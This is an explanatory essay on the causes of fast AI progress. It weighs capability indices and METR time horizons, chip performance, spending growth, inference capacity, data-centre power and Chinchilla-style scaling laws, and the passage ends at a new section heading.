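# Why AI has progressed so fast: public attention, self-taught participants and computing power

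## What is being explained, and what would count as a cause

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Research began in the middle of the twentieth century, and progress was slow for long stretches. It sped up around 2012, first in image recognition and later in language, and has sped up again since 2024. People commonly give three reasons. AI attracted public attention, and then money and talent. Many people taught themselves the subject from free material online and joined in. Computing power grew, because graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once) became faster and companies used them to build larger models. These reasons could all be true to some degree. Weighing them requires a clear account of what happened and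 a way to distinguish causes from things that merely happened at the same time.

A model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. A computer sets these numbers during training. It runs the model on an example, measures how wrong the output is, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and for the largest models it exceeds 10²⁵ (a one followed by twenty-five zeros). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers.

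### Two ways to measure the pace

The pace of progress is how much the capability of the best models (frontier models) rises in a year. Capability is hard to measure because it has no natural unit. A single benchmark is not enough, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones near the maximum, so it distinguishes only the models in between.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, gets round this by pooling benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model. Examiners use a similar idea to compare pupils who sat different papers. In the formula Epoch AI published for a companion index that covers only mathematics, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the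 question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Fitting all the results together puts abilities and difficulties on one scale, so a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

On this index, GPT-4 had about 126 points in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 had 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI draws straight lines through the models that set a record on release. The line for older models rises by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and first appeared in September 2024, rises by 14. The reasoning-model line, fitted to releases up to June 2026, reaches 166 when extended to mid-September 2026. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra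 leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported a score of 166 for that month's leading model.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, uses a more familiar unit: human working time. In the method behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity while METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, which one can write as

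*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for a task and *β* is how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. So *h*, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It is a measure of difficulty, and the agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Nor does it mean a coin toss on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

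In January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time of the horizon at 196.5 days over the whole record since 2019, and at 130.8 days for models since 2023. Soon afterwards the test began to run out of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 14 hours, and by May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

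### What the measures miss

An error in the level of the time horizon matters little when the question is how fast AI is progressing. If every human time in METR's data were too long by the same factor, the whole trend line would shift but its slope would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026) confirmed this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Errors that grow with task length matter more because they change the slope. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in early 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of older models fell by less. METR may also have given its harder tasks to its more skilled people, which would make those tasks look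 shorter than they are and growth look slower, but this remains untested.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While models are moving through the two-to-thirty-minute range, their progress will look faster on METR's chart than it is.

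The more serious doubt is that both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Those are also the tasks on which companies can most easily use reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries a task many times and the computer strengthens whatever led to success. Developers therefore tune their models, deliberately or not, to the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, and scores can rise more than general ability. The same tuning would raise both the ECI and the time horizon, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. A single score also hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra's 166 combines 170 in mathematics with 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but higher in software engineering, at 167.

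Models score lower on tests that are further from what they were trained to do. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80% success. Those estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap comes from how METR defines the horizon, since it times people who are new to a task and its tasks are tidier than most jobs. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October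 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This finding is harder to set aside because it concerns the rate of growth, though four months at one company is thin evidence. Models are also improving on the harder tasks. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

What needs explaining, then, is very fast progress on tasks with checkable answers, and progress at a less certain rate on everything else.

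### Fast progress and accelerating progress

A quantity that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold in a year. At that rate, a horizon of one hour reaches seven hours after one year and 48 after two. The growth rate is constant, but it feels like acceleration because the second year adds 41 hours and the first only six. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, the path is a straight line. Progress accelerates in the stricter sense only when the doubling time shrinks, which bends the line upward. The ECI behaves like a logarithmic scale in this respect, so a constant number of points a year corresponds to steady exponential growth.

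Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, on each of four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to early data and scored it on how well it predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the METR horizon and the mathematics index). The best description overall was a pair of straight lines, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. The fourth measure, from a programming test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This may be because developers had not trained for such conditions, or because the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Several other curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the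 size and date of the change are uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the break in April 2024, with progress of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

This leaves two things to explain: why progress has been fast for so long, and why it became faster around 2024. They may well have different causes. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Such steady growth could explain why progress has been fast, but not, by itself, why it sped up.

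The curve alone cannot show what caused the progress, as a case from spring 2026 illustrates. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its model Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, offered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that carry over from shorter tasks to longer ones, and researchers whom AI had made more productive. Todd thought the first two most plausible but could not rule out any of the four. By November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had given more weight to AI-assisted research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate as roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

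### Inputs, and what lies upstream of them

Three things go directly into making a model: computation, methods and data. Money, people and public attention matter indirectly, when they change one of these inputs. Roughly, attention brings users and investors, whose money pays for chips, data and salaries. Researchers use the chips to train models and to run experiments that help them find better methods. Better methods and more computation together produce a more capable model.

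Lists of "drivers" often mix the two levels. Epoch AI's dashboard, for example, puts compute, hardware performance, software efficiency and investment side by side. That is reasonable for an inventory, but giving each a percentage and adding them up would count the same gain twice, because investment works largely by buying compute.

A striking new model attracts attention, so attention is an effect of progress as well as a possible cause. The fact that the two rose together therefore does little to show that attention caused progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a more direct feedback loop, in which higher ECI scores yield more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI again.

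Computation and methods need a common currency if anyone is to compare them. Researchers use effective compute:

*E* = *A* × *C*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, and *A* is the efficiency gained through software progress, meaning better methods and data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes such gains as reaching the same capabilities with less computation, so *A* is the compute a capability needed with the old methods divided by the compute it needs with the new ones. If a certain score once took 10²⁴ FLOP and now takes 10²³, then *A* is 10, and a new training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount the old methods would have needed to match it. The formula assumes that *A* is the same for small and large models. Davidson raises the possibility that some methods help only at large scale, in which case the gains can't be cleanly separated into *A* and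 *C*.

### The counterfactual test

A factor caused fast progress if progress would have been slower without it. So for each factor, the question is how much later the same capability would have arrived if that factor had stayed at its earlier level.

In an invented example, training compute quadruples and efficiency doubles every year, so effective compute grows eightfold a year. A capability that needs 64 times the starting effective compute arrives after two years. If training compute stayed at its starting level, efficiency would have to double six times, which would take six years, so the capability would arrive four years late. If methods stayed fixed instead, compute would have to quadruple three times, which would take three years, so the capability would arrive one year late. These delays rank the two factors, but they are not shares of a whole, because they add up to five years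 when the capability took only two to arrive.

A factor can be indispensable to AI progress and still explain none of it. Nobody can train a model without electricity, but if the supply had stayed the same throughout, holding it fixed would not have delayed progress.

In practice, freezing one factor would usually affect the others. Researchers discover methods by running experiments on chips, so with compute frozen, methods would also have improved more slowly, and the true delay would exceed four years. But companies unable to buy more chips might have spent the money on researchers instead, which would have shortened the delay. This kind of substitution is the main difficulty in assessing the upstream factors, because if one group of investors or contributors had stayed away, another might have done the same thing a few months later.

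The popular explanation contains three claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

1. Public attention brought money, people and users into AI sooner, or in larger numbers, than they would otherwise have come, and capability rose as a result. The claim fails if the decisive investments came before the public took notice.
2. People who learned machine learning mainly outside a degree in it, from open resources, did work that advanced the most capable models. Large numbers of such people would not be enough to establish this, since others might have done the same work about as soon.
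3. Computing power grew through faster chips and larger models, and this growth raised capability. Here the growth and its sources need separate checks, because a company can also get more computation by buying more chips of the same speed, or by training a model of the same size for longer.

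## Faster chips, and more of them

Almost all recent progress in AI has come from neural networks, models that arrange their parameters in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a parameter called a weight, then adds up the products. Suppose a layer has two units, and a computer runs two training examples through it, each consisting of two numbers:

| | Example A: 5 and 7 | Example B: 6 and 8 |
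|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, weights 1 and 2 | 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 | 1×6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| Unit 2, weights 3 and 4 | 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 | 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 |

This is a matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Here one matrix holds the weights, another holds the examples, and their product holds the four sums. No sum uses the result of another, so four processors could do all of them at once. A layer of 10,000 units with 10,000 inputs each, working on 1,000 examples, gives ten million independent sums of 10,000 products. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes two more multiplications of the same size. Only the layers and the training steps have to be computed one after another.

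### From graphics cards to AlexNet

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in an ordinary computer, has a few cores that work quickly through varied instructions. Many of its transistors are used to store data near the cores and schedule instructions. A GPU uses far more of its transistors for arithmetic. This design suits graphics, which apply the same calculation to millions of pixels, and matrix multiplication, which repeats the same operations on many numbers.

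By the late 2000s, power limits were holding back CPU clock speeds, so manufacturers were adding cores instead. Neural networks were hard to divide among cores because each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) therefore looked for calculations within each step that could run at the same time. They trained networks on a desktop graphics card with 240 small cores and compared it with a dual-core CPU running well-optimised code. The card was 12.9 times as fast on a network with about 590,000 weights. On one with 45 million weights it was 72.6 times as fast, processing a million examples in 29 minutes instead of nearly 35 hours. Larger matrices contain more independent sums, so more cores stay busy while others wait for data. Networks built from many small matrices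 ran only about ten times as fast on the card.

A CPU with more cores would have narrowed the gap. Still, Raina and colleagues could train a network of this type with about 100 million parameters in roughly a day, where a CPU needed several weeks. The published networks they listed had fewer than 4 million. Their main difficulty was that copying numbers from the computer's memory to the graphics card could take far longer than multiplying them, so they kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches.

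Three years later, a network trained on GPUs won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a model with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet. It sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled images. They split the network across two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards because it was too large for the three gigabytes of memory on one, and training took five to six days. On test images from the 2010 contest, its first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, and all five of its best guesses were wrong 17.0% of the time. For the 2012 contest, they averaged the predictions of several such networks, and all five best guesses were wrong 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

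If the speedups of 2009 are any guide, AlexNet's five or six days of training on GPUs would have taken a CPU between about ten weeks and thirteen months, and researchers need many runs to find settings that work. A rich organisation could use thousands of CPU cores instead. In the same year, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 16,000 cores across 1,000 machines. Large networks were therefore possible without GPUs, but GPUs made them affordable for three people at a university. AlexNet also needed a large labelled dataset and several improvements in method to achieve its result.

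### The parts of computing growth

*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, an early paper on training with clusters of GPUs, called the two approaches "scaling out" (more machines) and "scaling up" (chips that do more arithmetic). Frontier developers do both, and they also train for longer. The training compute of a model is

*C* = *n* × *p* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *p* the peak operations per second of each chip, *u* the fraction of that peak which the run achieves, and *t* the length of the run in seconds. Suppose 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second run at 40% of that peak for 100 days. They perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a realistic size: Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

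Performance per dollar, which is *p* divided by the price of a chip, determines how much computing capacity a given budget buys. A chip can become much faster and still offer no better value if its price rises as quickly.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled data on more than 500 AI supercomputers, found that the capacity of the leading ones doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that the number of chips in the leading machines also grew about 1.6-fold a year, so faster chips and more chips contributed about equally to the growth in capacity.

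But training compute grew fivefold a year, twice as fast as the machines. The rest must have come from longer runs, runs that used more of a machine, or better use of each chip. None of these can double every year for long. Chips cannot exceed their peak speed, and if 100-day runs doubled in length each year, they would last more than two years after three doublings. By the end of such a run, chips bought at the start would be well behind new ones.

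The split between growth from more chips and growth from faster ones also changes from quarter to quarter. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs), shipped about 65% more of them, roughly 800,000. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that their combined computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. So the average TPU must have become about 20% more powerful in three months, because Google was moving to a newer model.

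### Where the gains per chip come from

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which started shipping in volume in 2025, delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Part of the performance gain comes from smaller transistors, because more of them fit on a chip. Most of the rest comes from tailoring chips more closely to neural networks.

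Lower precision, which means storing each number in fewer bits, is the simplest of these changes. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller and faster. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the operations per second and halves the amount of data the chip has to move. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors well, and developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 bits to 4 can increase operations per second up to eightfold. But a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

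Dedicated matrix units reduce the amount of data a chip has to fetch. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 individual multiplications. If a chip handled each one separately, it would fetch 128 numbers, two per multiplication. A circuit built for the whole block fetches the 32 numbers in the two matrices once and uses each of them four times. Nvidia added such circuits, called tensor cores, to its chips in 2017, and Google built its TPUs around larger ones. But these circuits do little for software that does not consist of matrix multiplication.

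Processors this fast have to wait if data reaches them too slowly. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, a gap engineers call the memory wall. HBM capacity per GPU rose by only about 3% from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation to its successor, Vera Rubin, according to *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), a post on Nvidia's own blog.

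Links between chips matter because a frontier model, like AlexNet before it, does not fit on one chip. The chips that share a model have to exchange results after almost every layer. On the H100, Nvidia's own link carries about seven times as much data per second as the standard connection inside a computer, according to the circuit-board company ALLPCB. Faster links raise *u*, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, without changing the peak on the specification sheet, so the usual figures for chip performance miss some progress.

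### Higher spending against better chips

In November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth in the cost of frontier training at 3.5-fold a year, and the growth in AI-chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, they come close to the observed growth in training compute, which is fivefold a year with a margin of four to six:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Because the two rates multiply, their contributions have to be compared using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 3.5 is 76% of the logarithm of 5.2, and the logarithm of 1.49 is the other 24%. So about three quarters of the growth comes from higher spending and one quarter from better chips. Spending here includes longer runs as well as more chips, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much.

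The close match is partly luck, because the series cover different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020, the performance trend starts in 2023, and Epoch AI's dashboard gives no starting year for cost. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has grown 1.32-fold a year, doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, the product is 4.6 and the share due to better chips falls below a fifth. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the 1.49 figure runs from 1.36 to 1.66, which corresponds to a share between 20% and 29%.

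Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures allow the same calculation with both parts taken from one period. They cover AI chips sold worldwide, for all purposes, in constant 2025 dollars:

| Period | Spending on chips | Performance per dollar | Share of growth from better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | ×4.1 | ×0.98 | none |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | ×2.5 | ×1.4 | 29% |
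| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | ×1.6 | ×1.8 | 57% |
| Whole period | ×15.9 | ×2.5 | 25% |

Averaged over the whole period, the share is again one quarter, but it changed a lot along the way. In 2023 buyers simply bought far more chips. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, because Nvidia sold the same H100 at much the same price. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which made up nearly four fifths of spending by the end of 2025. A GB300, the later Blackwell model, offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 did at its 2025 price. During 2025, better chips contributed more than higher spending did.

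These figures have some known biases. They rely on peak speeds from specification sheets and one typical price per chip. In these figures, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the value of an H100, but Google pays only what its TPUs cost to make, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. The performance measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision scores no higher. But a developer who can train at the lower precision gets up to twice as many FLOP for the same money. For such developers, the measure understates what better chips contributed.

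Company accounts support the estimate that spending grows 3.5-fold a year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they measure more than training.

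Applying the counterfactual test to these rates gives a more lopsided result than the split into quarters. At 3.5 × 1.49 a year, training compute grows about 140-fold in three years. If spending had grown as before but chips had offered no better value, the same growth would have taken just under four years, a delay of one year. If chips had improved but spending had stayed level, it would have taken more than twelve years. But companies might have spent less if chips hadn't improved, because cheaper computing is a reason to buy more of it. They would also have needed much more electricity for the same work. One year is therefore probably an underestimate of the delay, though it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for better chips to have mattered more than higher spending.

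### Why inference capacity has grown faster than raw compute

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold between 2025 and 2026, while the raw 8-bit computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. The figures differ, even though they describe the same stock of chips, because inference depends on properties other than raw computing power.

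A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip has to read from memory both the model's weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* describes this step as "serial and memory-bandwidth bound", meaning that its speed depends on how fast the chip can read from memory.

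A rough calculation shows how much longer a chip can spend reading a model's weights than doing arithmetic with them. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 100 gigabytes. On a chip that can read 8 terabytes per second and perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, reading the weights for one token takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter, takes 0.04 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their number would not make the chip generate text any faster.

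Operators reduce the waste by processing many requests together, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. In this example, about 300 requests would keep the arithmetic units fully used. But each request has its own KV cache, which grows with the length of the text, and AI agents work through very long texts. Their caches fill the memory and take up the bandwidth. Linking more chips helps because each holds part of the model and all can read at once.

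*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The combined memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. That is much closer to 4.6 than to 2.6, which suggests that memory explains most of the difference, though the periods don't match exactly. No single index can suit every use, because the balance between arithmetic, memory speed and memory size differs between a chatbot and an agent that operates a computer, and between model designs (*Heterogeneous Computing*, 2026).

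Nvidia reports still larger gains for Vera Rubin. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gives it up to 30 times the agent output per megawatt of the GB300 system. The memory on each GPU has hardly grown, so the improvement must come from elsewhere. Elmeleegy credits the joint design of chips, networks, storage and software, which keeps less data in the fastest memory and fetches the rest before the GPU needs it. The figure is a vendor's best case on a workload that suits the product. Rubin also can't explain much of the growth so far, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI.

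Inference also matters for training, because the repeated attempts in reinforcement learning are inference. A developer's useful computing for this kind of training can therefore grow more than its FLOP count does.

### Power, construction time and parts

A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so a million of them need a gigawatt, roughly as much as a million American homes. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. But Epoch AI observes that efficiency has improved at about the same rate as performance per dollar, so each dollar spent on chips still adds roughly the same demand for electricity.

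In Epoch AI's data, the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months) since August 2024, when it stood at 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record for power at a single site has grown only 2.3-fold a year (doubling every ten months), according to *AI data centers*. More efficient chips account for the difference, about 1.4-fold a year. Without them, a site that had secured a gigawatt would have needed more power to add computing capacity.

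In November 2026 the largest known AI data center was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The next large step on Epoch AI's list is Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing bigger opens before then, the record will take about eleven months to double instead of seven. Companies can partly get around the limits of a single site by spreading a training run over several, but communication between the chips is then slower.

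A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises almost thirtyfold in that time. To stay on that trend, a company has to commit to a site when its largest training run is about a thirtieth of the size the site is meant for. Because construction takes so long, a company with new money cannot add much capacity within a year, except by outbidding others for existing chips and buildings.

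The supply of parts is just as tight. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were this memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. The processors themselves were not in short supply. AI chips used more than 90% of all high-bandwidth memory that year, and the memory's price jumped in early 2026. In November Elmeleegy still described supply as tightening and expected prices to keep rising. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When companies use more of their scarce chips to serve users, they have fewer left for training.

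The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, during the first rush to buy Nvidia's H100s. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. If sales rise 2.5-fold every year, 84% of all capacity ever sold is less than two years old, so a shortage of new chips would slow the growth of the total almost at once.

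Training compute has been growing twice as fast as these sales, so the largest training runs' share of the world's AI computing power roughly doubles each year. This cannot continue indefinitely, because a run that used 1% of what all AI chips can compute in a year would need 16% after four years and all of it before the end of the seventh year. Epoch AI expects the present trends to last through 2030, which is possible at these rates. For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year much beyond that, growth in chip production would have to speed up again.

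## How scaling up existing models produces capability

Scaling up means training the same kind of model with more parameters and more data, which takes more training compute. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had much the same design as GPT-2 from a year earlier but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in total. A new method instead changes the design or the training procedure so that a given amount of compute yields a better model. Most new models combine the two, so to measure the effect of size alone, researchers train models of many sizes with the same design.

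A language model first learns to predict text, a stage known as pre-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of success with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "chocolate" gets 25%, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If it gets 50%, the loss is 0.69. The model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of these token losses over a large body of text it has not trained on. A loss of 1.39 is equivalent to a blind choice among four equally likely tokens.

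### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that many researchers still use:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from having a finite model, and *B*/*D*^*β* the extra loss from having finite data. Researchers find the constants *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* by training many models and fitting the curve to the results. (*E* and *A* are the customary letters here and have nothing to do with effective compute.)

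Training compute follows from the same two quantities:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP, and adjusting the parameters takes another four.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their fit gives *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752. Adding *E* gives a loss of 1.974. Each row of the table has ten times the compute of the row above, split evenly between parameters and tokens, so each grows by √10, or about 3.2.

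| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 | 0.035 |

Returns diminish because the loss cannot fall below 1.817, and each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above that floor. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

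The third decimal place is for illustration only. The largest models in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters, so even the first row is an extrapolation, and the standard error of *E* alone is 0.03. Other formulas may extrapolate better. *Skaling* (2026) tested a modified law on models far outside the range used for fitting. In one test its error was 1.57, against 9.82 for the formula above, but in another the errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46.

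### How much model and how much data

Two years before Hoffmann's study, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. This means that each doubling of one of these inputs cuts the loss by the same few percent. Some of the trends held as the input grew more than ten-million-fold. Developers could therefore estimate how good a model would be before paying to train it, which was rare in AI research.

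Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers use their compute budget to train very large models on a modest amount of data and stop training early, because larger models learn more from each token. They estimated that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73, where *C* is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. GPT-3 and Google DeepMind's Gopher were accordingly trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

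Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so each should rise 3.2-fold when compute rises tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks and, being smaller, took less compute to run. With the constants above, Gopher's split between parameters and tokens gives a loss of 1.992 and Chinchilla's gives 1.974. A model with Chinchilla's proportions would have reached 1.992 with little more than half the compute, so the correction was a form of software progress equivalent to almost doubling the compute.

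Most of the disagreement came from how parameters were counted. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point out that Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, the table that converts each token into numbers, and worked with small models, in which that table holds a large share of the parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows that Kaplan's method counts only 0.33 million parameters in a model with 5.2 million, a shortfall of 94%, compared with 8% for a model with 900 million. Small models therefore looked much smaller than they were, which made the ideal size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study under Kaplan's conditions, they got nearly Kaplan's exponent.

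Hoffmann's team also made a mistake in one of their three methods, which implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The other two implied about 20, the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early, and their corrected fit also gives about 20.

### Small falls in loss and large gains on tasks

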